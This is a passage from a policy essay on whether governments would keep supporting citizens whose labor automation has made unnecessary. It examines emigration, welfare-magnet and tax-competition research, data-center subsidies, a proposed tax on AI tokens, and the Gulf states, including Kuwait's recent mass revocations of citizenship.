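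The effect of emigration on an autocracy may depend as much on where people go as on how many leave, and dictators seem to understand this. *Restraining the huddled masses* (Miller and Peters, 2018) used half a century of data on migration between countries to estimate how many people would be expected to leave each autocracy, and where they would go, given its geography and economy. Autocracies with more expected economic emigration were more likely to survive, and allowed people to leave more freely. But autocracies whose emigrants went disproportionately to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration in response.

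Emigrants can also help people at home resist. Johnson (2014), in *Emigrants and the Onset of Civil War*, found support for the idea that money emigrants send home can pay for challenges to the state, which makes civil war more likely. The study also found that emigrants make war less likely by publicizing conditions at home, which reduces governments' uncertainty about what they face.

The best evidence that emigration can lead to reform comes from Sweden, which lost more than a million people to America in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz compared places where severe frosts had set off an early wave of emigration with places that had escaped the frosts. Where more people left, the labor movement grew larger, strikes were more common and local governments later spent more on welfare. Swedish employers needed the workers who remained,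 and those workers could credibly threaten to leave too. Citizens whose labor is no longer needed would gain much less from a labor shortage.

Evidence from modern Sweden is less encouraging. *Emigration and radical right populism* found that when people moved out of a Swedish voting precinct, the radical right gained votes there and the Social Democrats lost the most. The study attributes this partly to grievances among those left behind, which established parties failed to address. This is hardly a sign that governments respond to departures by looking after the people who stay, though it need not mean lower benefits, since radical-right parties often defend support for native citizens.

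### Would a portable income make idle people welcome?

Countries that turn away the unemployed often compete for foreign retirees. Panama gives residence to people with a lifetime pension of at least $1,000 a month, and offers them discounts on restaurants, flights and other purchases. Thailand admits people aged 50 or over who have an income of 65,000 baht a month or enough savings. One Portuguese visa accepts income from pensions, rents and dividends, and in 2026 its basic requirement for a single person was €920 a month, the minimum wage. Within the EU, a pensioner's home country usually pays for their health care after they move, so the new country gains their spending without bearing the largest public cost.

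Governments want foreign retirees because someone else pays for them. A citizen with a dividend from machine-owned industries could look much the same to an immigration officer, especially if the citizen owned the shares. A payment that a parliament could cancel next year would be less convincing, which is why Panama asks for a lifetime pension.

The dividend would help people escape, but it might not give them much leverage. Suppose a government pays each idle citizen $1,000 a month, spends $300 on services for them and gets $200 back in sales tax. If one of them moves abroad and keeps the dividend, the government loses the $200 but saves the $300, a net gain of $100. The landlords and shopkeepers who used to receive the other $800 would object, so idle citizens' leverage would depend on how much influence those people had.

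People can take an income abroad only as long as the government or company that pays it allows. If enough money followed people abroad, the government might stop the money from leaving instead of improving conditions at home. Portugal once let foreign retirees receive their pensions almost untaxed, and Finland and Sweden responded by canceling their tax treaties with Portugal so they could tax the pensions. The United States stops Supplemental Security Income, its benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, once a recipient has been abroad for about a month. Alaska pays a yearly dividend from its oil fund only to residents who intend to stay in the state.

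Host countries might also become less welcoming as more people arrived. Foreign retirees now bring business to waiters, builders and nurses, who therefore have reason to want more of them to come. If machines did that work too, most of the newcomers' money would go to the owners of the machines and the land, and the main effect on other residents would be higher rents.

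## Competition over taxes and welfare benefits

If a government supports idle citizens from its own budget, poor people from elsewhere might move in to claim benefits, and the companies and investors whose taxes fund those benefits might leave. Either would give the government a reason to reduce them.

### The fear of attracting the poor

According to what economists call the welfare magnet hypothesis, generous benefits attract poor people from elsewhere. Suppose a town pays 1,000 people $1,000 a month each, for a total of $1 million, and then raises the payment by 10%. If nobody moves, the total also rises by 10%. If the higher payment attracts 5% more recipients, the town pays $1,100 to 1,050 people, and the total rises by 15.5%. A town that instead cuts the payment by 10% and loses 5% of its recipients saves 14.5%, partly because other towns now support the people who left. If all towns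 respond to this incentive, the result may be a race to the bottom, in which each pays less because the others do.

England's Parliament acted on this fear in 1662. Each parish supported its own poor from a local property tax. In the preamble to the *Poor Relief Act 1662*, Parliament complained that poor people settled "where there is the best Stocke" and the largest commons, used up what was there and moved on. It added that parishes would not lay in supplies for the poor if strangers could devour them. The act let parish officers complain about a newcomer within forty days of arrival. Two magistrates could then send the newcomer back if his or her home was worth less than £10 a year in rent and he or she seemed likely to need relief.

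According to Boyer's *English Poor Laws*, parishes used this power selectively to keep out single women, older workers and men with large families, whose support was likely to cost more than their work was worth. From 1795, most newcomers could not be removed until they applied for relief, but parishes could still remove unmarried pregnant women at once.

The same parishes could be generous to people whose labor they expected to need again. Grain farmers, who dominated most rural parish meetings, wanted many laborers at harvest and few in winter. They laid men off in the slack months and let them live on relief, which shopkeepers and other taxpayers helped pay for. Boyer thinks this partly explains why England spent so much more on relief than continental countries did between 1795 and 1834. A citizen whose labor was no longer needed would have been in the same position as the older worker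 whom the parish sent away, since no farmer would want to hire either of them at the next harvest.

### Do poor people move for benefits?

Moving is expensive for people poor enough to need help, but immigrants have already paid to move, so choosing a more generous destination may cost them little extra. The economist George Borjas looked for this difference in American census data, and NBER's *Immigrants Tend to Live in High Welfare Benefit States* (1999) summarizes his work. By 1990, California's cash benefits for poor families were almost the highest in the country.

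| Households in 1990 | Share of those not on welfare who lived in California | Share of those on welfare who lived in California |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the US | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| Immigrants | 27.6% | 37.6% |
| Immigrants who had arrived in the previous five years | 28.9% | 45.4% |

The pattern remained when Borjas left out Mexicans, or people from countries that sent many refugees. But California could have attracted less-educated immigrants for other reasons, such as jobs, and they would have been more likely to claim welfare wherever they lived.

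Denmark offers a better test, because it changed benefits for some immigrants and not for others. In July 2002 it cut benefits by up to half for new arrivals from outside the EU and four associated countries, who had to live in Denmark for seven years to get the full amount. A center-left government restored the benefits in 2012. Its successor cut them again in 2015 and advertised the cut in Lebanese newspapers to discourage refugees.

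Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, compared these immigrants with those from the EU, whose benefits stayed the same. Relative to earlier trends, immigration from the two groups moved together for two decades, diverged after 2002, converged after 2012 and diverged again after 2015. The cut reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7% of the affected immigrants already in the country. This implies an elasticity of 1.3, so cutting benefits by 10% would reduce net immigration by about 13%. The number of people who came to work or study, whom the cut did not affect, hardly changed. Agersnap and colleagues point out that Danish benefits would not persuade many people to leave Afghanistan, but they do affect whether someone who has already decided to leave chooses Denmark or Sweden.

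The true effect is probably much smaller. Adema (2026), in a comment also titled *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, notes that the Danish study measured immigration by changes in the number of immigrants aged 30 and over, so it counted people already living in Denmark as they turned 30. Measured by actual arrivals and departures, the average shortfall between 2002 and 2011 was 1,900 people a year instead of 3,900. Denmark had also been receiving many Afghans and Iraqis, and fewer of them came to the Nordic countries after 2001. After adjusting for such changes, Adema found elasticities of at most 0.28 for arrivals and 0.14 for the number of immigrants living in Denmark, neither clearly different from zero. Even these may be too high, because Denmark also tightened its rules on asylum and family reunion when it cut benefits. The estimate for asylum applications was larger, at 0.77, but very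 uncertain.

If recipients in the invented town responded as weakly as the 0.14 figure implies, a 10% raise would attract 1.4% more of them and cost the town 11.5% more. The extra 1.5 points would deter few governments that wanted the raise.

American evidence also suggests that generous benefits attract few poor people from other states. *Do Welfare Magnets Attract?* used surveys from the 1980s and found that poor people hardly ever left their home state, and that too few moved to generous states to affect welfare budgets. Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the “Race to the Bottom” in State Welfare Policy*, studied states from 1960 to 1990. A state's poverty rate rose by only 0.05 percentage points the year after neighboring states cut benefits by 10% and it did not. It rose by 0.86 points when retail wages fell by 10% in neighboring states but not at home. Poor people seem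 to have moved for work far more than for welfare.

That finding is less reassuring about a future without jobs. If no place offered work, people would have one less reason to stay where they were or to choose a place with low benefits. Differences in benefits might then matter much more than they did to people who could look for a job.

### Do governments cut benefits anyway?

A government can fear that generous benefits will attract poor people from elsewhere, even if they attract very few. Peterson and Rom (1990), in *Welfare Magnets*, argued that American states had cut benefits by more than a third since 1970, after inflation, as each tried to avoid becoming a haven for the poor. They also believed that higher benefits did attract poor people. Berry and colleagues reply that Peterson and Rom did not account properly for wages and jobs, which tend to be better in generous states. When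 Berry and colleagues left most of those factors out of their own model, their estimate of how strongly benefits attract poor people more than tripled.

Their estimate of competition between states was also small. When neighbors cut monthly benefits by an average of $1, a state cut its own by 6 cents the next year and by 21 cents over five years. In 1969 the Supreme Court struck down rules that made newcomers wait, usually for a year, before they could claim welfare. States responded by cutting benefits by about $16 a month, when the average was $660. They would probably have cut much more if they had been very afraid of attracting migrants.

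States rarely needed to announce a cut, because inflation reduced what an unchanged benefit could buy. In the 1,440 yearly decisions that Berry and colleagues examined, states lowered the dollar amount only 112 times and left it unchanged 625 times. This fits a different account of competition, by the political scientist Craig Volden (2002). In *Inequality and Competition in State Redistributive Systems*, Choi and Neshkova (2019) summarize his view that states want to raise benefits but hesitate to do so before their neighbors. Recipients lose under either account, but a state that is waiting for its neighbors might raise benefits quickly if they all agreed to do so together.

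Other studies find stronger competition. *Asymmetric Policy Interaction among Subnational Governments* found that between 1983 and 1994 states responded more to neighbors' cuts than to neighbors' increases. A temporary cut in one state could therefore leave benefits lower in several. Choi and Neshkova found strong competition over cash aid between 2005 and 2011. Dahlberg and Edmark (2008) estimated in *Is there a "race-to-the-bottom" in the setting of welfare benefit levels?* that Swedish municipalities cut benefits by about 41 kronor for every 100 their neighbors cut. Their method is more convincing than most because it relies on the central government's placement of refugees, which changed some municipalities' welfare costs for reasons their neighbors did not control. Swedish municipalities are much smaller than American states, so moving between them is easier.

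For people displaced by machines, the link between a state's benefits and its wages may matter more than the link between its benefits and those of neighboring states. Berry and colleagues found that a state cut its monthly benefit by 14 cents for every $1 fall in its own retail wages, probably to keep low-paid work more attractive than welfare. If automation pushed down wages, governments following the same rule would cut support for people without jobs, and they would have a reason to do so until there was no work left to encourage.

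National governments can also treat newcomers worse than citizens. EU countries passed 176 bills on refugees' and migrants' welfare between 2000 and 2019, and several of them cut benefits (Dustmann et al., 2024, *Refugee Benefit Cuts*). Countries can also refuse entry to most poor foreigners, so the risk that generous benefits will attract poor migrants gives them little reason to cut what their own citizens receive. Towns and states inside a country usually can't do either, so competition over benefits is most dangerous among them.

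### When taxpayers can leave

Piven, in *The Race Among the States in Welfare Benefits*, thinks research on welfare magnets has focused on the poor when it should have focused on the rich. The rich can move their money without moving themselves, and politicians listen to them more than to the poor.

In 1986 the economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski modeled a town that pays for public services by taxing capital, such as machines and shops. Its residents cannot leave, but investors can, and they insist on the same return after tax that they could get elsewhere. If the town raises its tax, they withdraw capital until what remains earns enough extra to cover the increase. Residents then have less equipment to work with, so their wages and rents fall. In the end, they bear the whole cost of the tax. The cost to them of each extra dollar of revenue is

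1 / (1 − *ε*),

where *ε* is the percentage of capital that leaves when the tax rate rises by 1% of its current level.

Suppose the town raises its tax on $100 million of capital from 2% to 2.02%. The increase costs residents about $20,000 in wages and rents. It would bring in another $20,000 if no capital left, but if 0.4% leaves, the town collects only about $12,000 more. Each extra dollar of revenue then costs residents $1.67, so they will support the increase only if another dollar of public services is worth at least $1.67 to them. If every town raised its tax together, the capital would have nowhere to go and the additional 67 cents would disappear.

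Idle residents who own nothing, by contrast, have no wages or rents to lose, so they would vote to raise the tax until *ε* reached 1, at which point departing capital would reduce revenue by as much as the higher rate increased it. Even if they were a majority, they could not gain by raising it further.

Wildasin (2021), in *Approaches to Tax Competition*, considers "race to the bottom" a misleading name for tax competition, because governments in the model tax and spend too little but do not cut either to zero. He traces the phrase to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1933 that American states competing to register companies were in a race "not of diligence, but of laxity".

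Wildasin also shows that the problem disappears if the town can charge every resident the same fixed tax. The town then stops taxing capital and buys whatever services residents want. This would not help people who have no money. Competition works efficiently in such models when a town charges newcomers what they cost it, but charging people for their own welfare benefits would cancel the benefits. Wildasin therefore describes the efficient amount of redistribution under these conditions as zero, while noting that fairness is a separate question.

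Competition for a single investment can be even harsher. Suppose a factory would bring either of two states $100 million in taxes and local income, and the company has no preference between them. If one state offers a $20 million tax break and the other offers $30 million, each has a reason to keep outbidding the other until the offers reach $100 million. The winner then gains nothing overall, although the company would have built in one of the two states without any tax break. If the factory were worth only $80 million to one state, the other could win by offering slightly more than that and keep almost $20 million.

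If a state waives a conventional factory's taxes, the factory still pays wages to local people. A fully automated factory would pay hardly any wages, so the state would gain little from hosting it tax-free.

### Corporate taxes and the global minimum

The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 24% by the early 2020s, and has changed little since. The United States cut its federal rate from 35% to 21% in 2018. But among OECD members, corporate tax revenue rose from a little over 2% of GDP in 1980 to more than 3% in the early 2020s, because profits grew and governments removed some deductions. Competition pushed rates down, but governments could still tax companies.

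In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays 5% on $100 million of profit in one country, another government can collect the missing $10 million. The first country therefore gains nothing by keeping its rate low, and may as well collect the money itself. Dozens of countries have put the rules into law.

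The agreement leaves some room for competition. It exempts profit equal to a small percentage of a company's local payroll, buildings and equipment, so a country can still offer low taxes to a company that builds something there, such as a data center, which has little payroll but a lot of equipment. Governments can also collect the tax and return part of it through certain subsidies.

American companies now get separate treatment under the minimum tax agreement. President Trump rejected the agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American firms. The other members of the G7 group of rich democracies conceded that June. In January 2026 the wider group of countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the two rules that let other governments tax their low-taxed profits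 elsewhere. These companies still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its own borders. They also pay an American minimum tax on foreign profits, but its rate is somewhat lower, and they can offset profits from low-tax countries against those from high-tax ones. Most of the leading AI firms are American, so the minimum tax is weakest for the companies whose profits might one day have to support citizens whose labor is no longer needed.

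### Tax breaks for data centers

American states have been competing for the data centers that run AI. About three dozen offer data centers special tax breaks, mostly by exempting computers and other equipment from sales tax. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies to companies, has found that the lost revenue is growing much faster than states expected. Virginia gave up about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Texas raised its estimate of lost revenue for the same year from $130 million to $1 billion within two years.

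Few people work in data centers once they open. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center had about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, although construction could employ 1,500 people at its peak. A tax break for a data center therefore resembles the case of the automated factory, in which the state gives away most of what it could have gained.

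Even so, there is a reasonable case for the tax breaks. The same auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come to the state without it. Local governments in Virginia can still tax the equipment every year, and one locality got almost a third of its revenue from data centers. But the 90% estimate applies only to Virginia dropping its exemption alone. If all states had dropped theirs, companies would still have needed to build most of the data centers somewhere.

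In 2026 some politicians tried to withdraw their states from the bidding. Governor Katie Hobbs of Arizona asked the legislature in January to end the state's exemption. In February Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed a two-year pause in new tax breaks, and Virginia's Senate proposed a budget that would end that state's exemption in 2027. Lawmakers in several states, including New York and Georgia, introduced bills to pause construction. Many towns and counties were already refusing or delaying projects because residents objected to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Microsoft promised in January not to ask for local property tax breaks and to pay its full share of electricity costs.

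This resistance gives idle residents some leverage, because they can vote for the council that grants building permits. How much leverage they have depends on how many other places would accept the project. If one county turns down a data center, the company may just build it in the next county, but if most counties refuse, the company has to offer better terms.

### Could a state live on taxes from AI firms?

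Taxes on labor would not support many citizens without jobs. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, borrows a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor. If people's taxable work responds moderately to taxes (an elasticity of 0.5), the maximum is 46% of GDP when workers earn 60% of all income, and under 10% of GDP when they earn a tenth. Taxing profits is difficult because AI firms can shift them abroad by transferring their software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

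Ireland already depends on a few companies that could move elsewhere. Ten corporate groups, mostly American, paid more than half of its corporation tax in 2024. Ireland has collected very large sums from them, partly because it was careful not to drive them away. When the European Commission ordered it in 2016 to recover €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government fought the order in court alongside Apple and lost in 2024. Ireland accepted the 15% minimum tax rate for large companies without a mass departure, but its competitors were adopting the same minimum.

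A state that relied on AI firms for revenue could find itself in a similar position. In Clark, Golder and Golder's terms, the government would need the firms, which could leave, but would not need idle citizens, who could not. Governments would have some protection, because data centers cannot move and good sites with enough electricity are scarce. But chips become outdated within several years, and a firm could put their replacements in another country. Wildasin similarly argues that capital in general cannot escape a new tax immediately, but that in the long run the whole burden falls on whatever cannot move.

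Irwin and colleagues suggest taxing AI where people use it. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The customer's government would add a percentage to the bill, so a 10% tax on $100 of use would raise $10 wherever the data center was. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, although people who run models on their own computers would be harder to tax. A firm could avoid the tax only by giving up its customers in that country, which would hurt it much more than moving a subsidiary.

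The proposal has two weaknesses as a source of income for idle citizens. First, it would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from using AI. A shoe factory run by AI would pay nothing on its tokens, so the state would also have to tax the shoes. Second, firms would probably pass some of the tax on in higher prices, so idle citizens would pay part of it out of their own benefits.

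Powerful countries may also object. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on the revenue of large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues recognize that the leading AI countries might block a token tax, and want governments to pass one while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. The United States could tax its own AI firms more easily than Canada or Ireland could, because the firms' headquarters, staff and much of their computing are there, but the revenue would help only the people the United States chose to support.

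### Ways to limit the competition

Within a country, a higher level of government can pay for benefits so that towns and states have less reason to avoid the poor. Before 1865, some English landowners kept laborers from living in their parishes and left neighboring parishes to support them. Parishes already belonged to unions, and *The Poor Law Bord* explains that from 1865 Parliament made each parish pay into its union's fund according to the value of its property, however many poor people lived there. Sending a poor family to another parish in the union therefore no longer saved money.

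A federal government can also help by paying part of what states spend on benefits. Suppose it pays 60%. An extra $10 million in benefits then costs a state $4 million. With a fixed grant, the state would pay the full $10 million. In 1996, the US federal government switched to fixed grants for cash aid to families but kept paying a percentage of state spending on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Choi and Neshkova found less competition over Medicaid and think the difference in funding helps explain it.

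Peterson and Rom proposed a national minimum benefit, which would stop states from undercutting one another below that level. The minimum would protect recipients only if national voters wanted it to be decent and it kept up with prices. It would also need national funding, because a poor state might otherwise be unable to afford it.

No government above the national level can pay for benefits everywhere or force countries to provide them. Countries can instead coordinate their taxes, as they did with the 15% minimum corporate tax, but the exemption for American companies shows how much such agreements depend on a few powerful countries. A group of countries could still tax sales to their own residents, or charge companies for access to their markets, without every tax haven agreeing.

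Land is the safest thing to tax because it cannot be moved. If a city taxes land value at 3% a year, the owner of land worth $1 million owes $30,000 a year whether it holds a data center or a parking lot. The owner cannot avoid the loss by selling, because buyers will pay less for land that is taxed. Governments can treat minerals and radio frequencies similarly. If machines made land near power plants much more valuable, a land tax could capture some of that gain without driving the machines away. But landowners could fund parties that promised to repeal the tax, and idle citizens would need enough political influence to stop them.

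## Citizens and noncitizens in the Gulf states

Oil and gas reserves, like land, cannot be moved abroad to avoid taxes. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have relied on oil and gas revenue for decades, while foreigners have done most of the work. These states come closer than any other countries to being able to pay their citizens without needing their labor, and both sides cite them. Optimists can say that rulers with little economic use for their citizens have still given them homes, medical care and well-paid jobs. Skeptics can answer that this generosity reaches only a small group, and that the rulers treat most residents harshly.

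### What citizens receive

Kuwait publishes the fullest figures. In June 2026 it had 5.31 million residents, 3.74 million of them foreigners (People Matters, *Kuwait introduces up to 10-year residency for people stripped of citizenship*). Only 32% of citizens, apparently counting children, were in the labor force, and citizens made up 14.2% of all workers (Madhyamam, *Indians remain Kuwait’s largest expatriate community as population reaches 5.31 million*). Foreigners held 96.4% of private-sector jobs (GPA, *Public-private employment divide persists*, 2026). Qatar and the UAE seldom publish separate figures for citizens, so the figures for their citizens are approximate.

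| | Citizens as a share of residents | Share of working citizens with state jobs | Main benefits besides free schools and health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 30% | 80% | Cheap power and fuel; a house or plot with an interest-free loan |
| Qatar | Roughly 10–12% | Over 80% | Free electricity and water; land and housing loans |
| UAE | Roughly 10% | Most, though fewer since a push into private jobs began in 2021 | Housing loans and grants; wage top-ups for citizens in private jobs |

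State jobs are the most expensive benefit. In Kuwait they pay 40 to 60% more than comparable private jobs, and the government's wage bill exceeds 31% of GDP, according to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Energy subsidies cost another 7% and the housing program about 4%, though more than 105,000 families are waiting for a home. Kuwait has the largest government wage bill in the Gulf relative to GDP but worse public services than its neighbors, so many of these jobs probably exist mainly to pass on oil money, although many state employees do teach, nurse or run the oil industry.

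### Keeping the circle small

The IMF estimates that Kuwait's state investment fund held assets worth about 640% of GDP at the end of 2025. That is roughly $1 trillion, or $640,000 per citizen. At the 5% return the IMF assumes, the fund would earn about $32,000 a year per citizen. If every foreign resident became a citizen, that would fall below $10,000. The government does not pay out the fund in this way, but citizens might still want few others to join them because each new citizen would reduce their share. The elite in Lizzeri and Persico's model has a similar reason to keep others out when politics is only about dividing money.

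According to GLMM's *Kuwait*, the country's 1959 nationality law recognized as citizens people who had settled there before 1920 and stayed, along with anyone born to a Kuwaiti father. Qatar and the UAE have similar rules, with cutoff dates of 1930 and 1925 respectively. A Kuwaiti woman married to a foreigner generally cannot pass on her citizenship. Naturalization is rare in all three countries. Since 2021 the UAE has allowed rulers and senior officials to nominate investors, scientists and artists for citizenship, but nobody can apply for it.

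Foreign workers enter the Gulf states under a sponsorship system called *kafala*. A citizen or local company sponsors the worker and is responsible to the state for them. Traditionally, workers could not change jobs without the sponsor's consent, and those who quit could lose the right to stay. The anthropologist Anh Nga Longva argued in *Walls Built on Sand* (1997) that sponsorship gave ordinary Kuwaitis a share in controlling the foreign majority. A Kuwaiti with little influence over the emir could still decide whether a cook or a driver stayed in the country. Qatar has let most workers change jobs without permission since 2020, but in July 2025 Kuwait began requiring foreigners in private companies to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

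Foreign workers in the Gulf states get little protection from being useful. Kuwait would stop functioning if they all left, but it can send any one of them home and hire a replacement. They cannot vote, and organizing a strike can get them deported. Citizens receive far more than foreign workers do, even though they do much less of the work.

The stateless people known as the Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without", have even less security. Most belong to northern tribes that moved across what are now the borders of Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites the historian Farah al-Naqib on how they became stateless. When Kuwait registered its citizens, townspeople could produce birth certificates and property deeds, but nomadic herders with few written records often could not. Estimates of their number in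 Kuwait run to around 100,000.

Before 1990, Bidoon made up much of the lower ranks of Kuwait's army and police. Until the mid-1980s they also received most of the social benefits citizens received. The government then withdrew many of those benefits, and after the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91 it dismissed many Bidoon from the forces. Their service did not win them citizenship or the vote, though conscripts elsewhere sometimes won the vote.

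From 2008, the UAE bought its stateless residents passports from the Comoros, a poor island state off East Africa. The passports gave them no right to live in the Comoros, but made them foreigners under the law of the UAE, where they had always lived. In *Offshore Citizens* (2019), the political scientist Noora Lori describes this policy and argues that governments can keep people in a temporary status for generations by never deciding whether they belong.

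### Why rulers look after citizens

Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) explains this generosity partly by rivalry between rulers and merchants. Before oil, Kuwait's ruler depended on customs duties from trading families, who forced him to accept an elected council in 1938. He shut it down within months. Oil money later allowed his successors to give the merchants contracts, land deals and protection from foreign competitors in return for staying out of politics. They also spent heavily on schools, clinics and jobs for ordinary Kuwaitis, who had little power of their own. This spending won the rulers supporters who owed nothing to the merchants.

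Rivalry inside the ruling family helped some of them too. Kuwait's constitution requires a majority of the National Assembly to confirm a crown prince. New Lines Magazine reports that one contender, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, registered large numbers of Bedouins as citizens with full political rights to gain their support. Crystal found that between 1963 and 1975, Bedouins rose from 21% to 45% of voters and from 14 to 23 of the assembly's 50 seats. The new citizens kept their rights even though Jaber al-Ali never became crown prince.

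Princes elsewhere in the Gulf have had less reason to do this. The political scientist Michael Herb, in *All in the Family* (1999), described ruling families that settle disputes by sharing out ministries among themselves. In such a family, a prince who needs his relatives' support more than the public's gains little from new voters.

Fear of unrest is the other obvious explanation. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait announced a grant of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and free basic foods for more than a year. It presented these as gifts for national anniversaries. That September Qatar raised civil servants' pay by 60%, although its citizens had hardly protested. Both states could afford this because they had so few citizens, and Kuwait's grant cost only about $4 billion. Saudi Arabia has far more oil, but its nearly 20 million citizens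 are too many to put on the state payroll. It has introduced a sales tax and pushed citizens toward private jobs.

Kinship and shared religion may also matter, though their effects are hard to separate from those of money. Bahrain, for example, has both less oil per citizen and a Sunni family ruling a mostly Shia population. In 2011 its government offered families money too, but soon turned to force, with Saudi and Emirati help, and later revoked the citizenship of hundreds of people.

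### Kuwait's parliament and the UAE's rulers

Kuwait and the UAE offer a rough test of whether citizens need a vote to be treated well. Kuwait's elected assembly could block laws and remove ministers. The UAE's Federal National Council can only give advice, and rulers appoint half of its 40 members and choose which citizens may vote for the others. Yet citizens of both countries have lived comfortably, so elections cannot be the main reason they are treated well.

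They do seem to have changed what citizens got. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb pointed out that most Kuwaiti voters worked for the state, while private companies paid little tax and mostly hired foreigners. Voters therefore had little to gain from business growth, and their representatives pressed for higher state salaries and obstructed many commercial projects. Kuwait's enormous wage bill fits this account. The UAE's ruling families, who profited from growth, brought in millions of foreigners and built Dubai into a center of trade and tourism. They did not need citizens' consent to do this, even though it left citizens a tenth of the population.

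Herb traces Kuwait's parliament largely to a foreign threat. Iraq claimed Kuwait when it became independent in 1961, and a constitution with an elected assembly helped the emir show that Kuwait was a real country. After the Iraqi invasion of 1990, according to New Lines Magazine, leading members of the ruling family concluded that wider participation would strengthen Kuwait's standing abroad and give it democratic legitimacy in another crisis. In 1994 the assembly gave the children of naturalized citizens full political rights, and in 2005 it gave women the vote. This is good evidence that a state may give its people a say in government to win support abroad, even if it doesn't need their labor. But the reforms depended on rulers continuing to think they needed that support.

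### Taking citizenship away

Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to power in December 2023 and dissolved the assembly in February 2024. On May 10, before the newly elected assembly had met, he dissolved it too and suspended parts of the constitution. The government had begun withdrawing people's citizenship in March, and with no assembly to object, it did so on a scale unprecedented in Kuwait.

Kuwait publishes no running total of citizenship withdrawals. In August 2025 the interior minister put the number at close to 50,000. The Newsroom Initiative, which tracks decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases by April 15, 2026, equal to 4.6% of citizens. The withdrawals have continued since. At least 415 people lost their citizenship in one batch in October, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026), and another 33 lost theirs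 on December 6, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000, or nearly one citizen in five, once spouses, children and grandchildren are included. This is hard to reconcile with official population figures. The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait records rise in population, with surge in expat numbers* reports that the number of citizens fell by only about 5,040 in 2025, to 1.562 million. Births would have offset some of the losses, but probably not that many. The higher estimate may describe people at risk of losing their citizenship more than people who have already lost it.

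Kuwait's government says it is revoking the citizenship of forgers and of people with a second nationality, which the country forbids. But most of those affected had obtained citizenship legally, according to New Lines Magazine. They include foreign-born wives of Kuwaiti men, many of whom had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti. In about two months from December 2024, 31,703 of them lost their citizenship. One mother told the magazine that she had depended on a state allowance for widows and housewives and now might not be able to pay her rent.

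A decree in April 2026 classed these decisions as acts of sovereignty that no court can review and allowed DNA tests in withdrawal cases, according to Arab Times' *Revised law redefines who qualifies as Kuwaiti citizen* (2026). It also repealed the 1994 reform, so the children of naturalized citizens are once again classed as naturalized. In August the emir barred naturalized citizens from voting, which they could previously do after 30 years, according to GMA News' *Kuwait strips naturalized citizens of voting rights*. People who lose their citizenship under many of the law's provisions also lose every benefit that came with it, KPMG (2026) notes.

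Political control explains the campaign better than saving money does. Removing 71,000 people would raise everyone else's share of the oil wealth by only about 5%, and the interior minister has said that some of the wives can get their privileges back if their security files are clean. Bedouins make up most of Kuwait's naturalized citizens, and after the reforms they became the core of the parliamentary opposition. One former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that the campaign's real target was Kuwaiti democracy.

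Oil wealth still helped create support for the campaign. From 2009 a satellite channel run by the politician Mohammed al-Juwaihel spread the idea that only families with pre-1920 roots were real Kuwaitis. Its followers accused Bedouins of being Saudis who had come "to seize Kuwait's wealth and resources". Al-Juwaihel won a seat in the assembly in 2012. Voters can therefore be as eager as rulers to restrict who counts as a citizen, and a free election would not necessarily protect people whose citizenship is disputed.

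The power to withdraw citizenship also helps a government punish critics. The grounds in Kuwait's new law include acts that affect loyalty to the country, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues Major Amendments to Kuwaiti Citizenship Law Under New Decree* (2026). In July 2026 a Kuwaiti activist took a letter to the embassy in London asking the emir for justice for her family. That evening she learned that she had lost her citizenship, according to GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents*. In an older case, Qatar accused members of the Ghufran clan of taking part in a failed attempt in 1996 to restore a deposed emir. In the mid-2000s it took citizenship from thousands of the clan's members, though it later restored it to many of them. They lost their citizenship because of rivalry within a ruling family, which had given Kuwaiti Bedouins political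 rights.

Kuwait's government stopped its weekly announcements of citizenship revocations when war with Iran began in February 2026 and missiles endangered everyone in the country. Within days of the April ceasefire, it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people.

Those who remain citizens have so far kept their main benefits without a parliament to defend them. The government has made some changes voters might have resisted. In March 2025 it allowed itself to borrow for the first time since 2017, and in January 2026 the body that oversees the civil service approved amendments tying allowances to performance. The IMF also wants a sales tax, slower pay growth and a cap on state hiring. If the government adopts these measures while oil income is low, that will show more clearly how much parliament was protecting citizens' benefits.

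### Visas for investors and skilled workers

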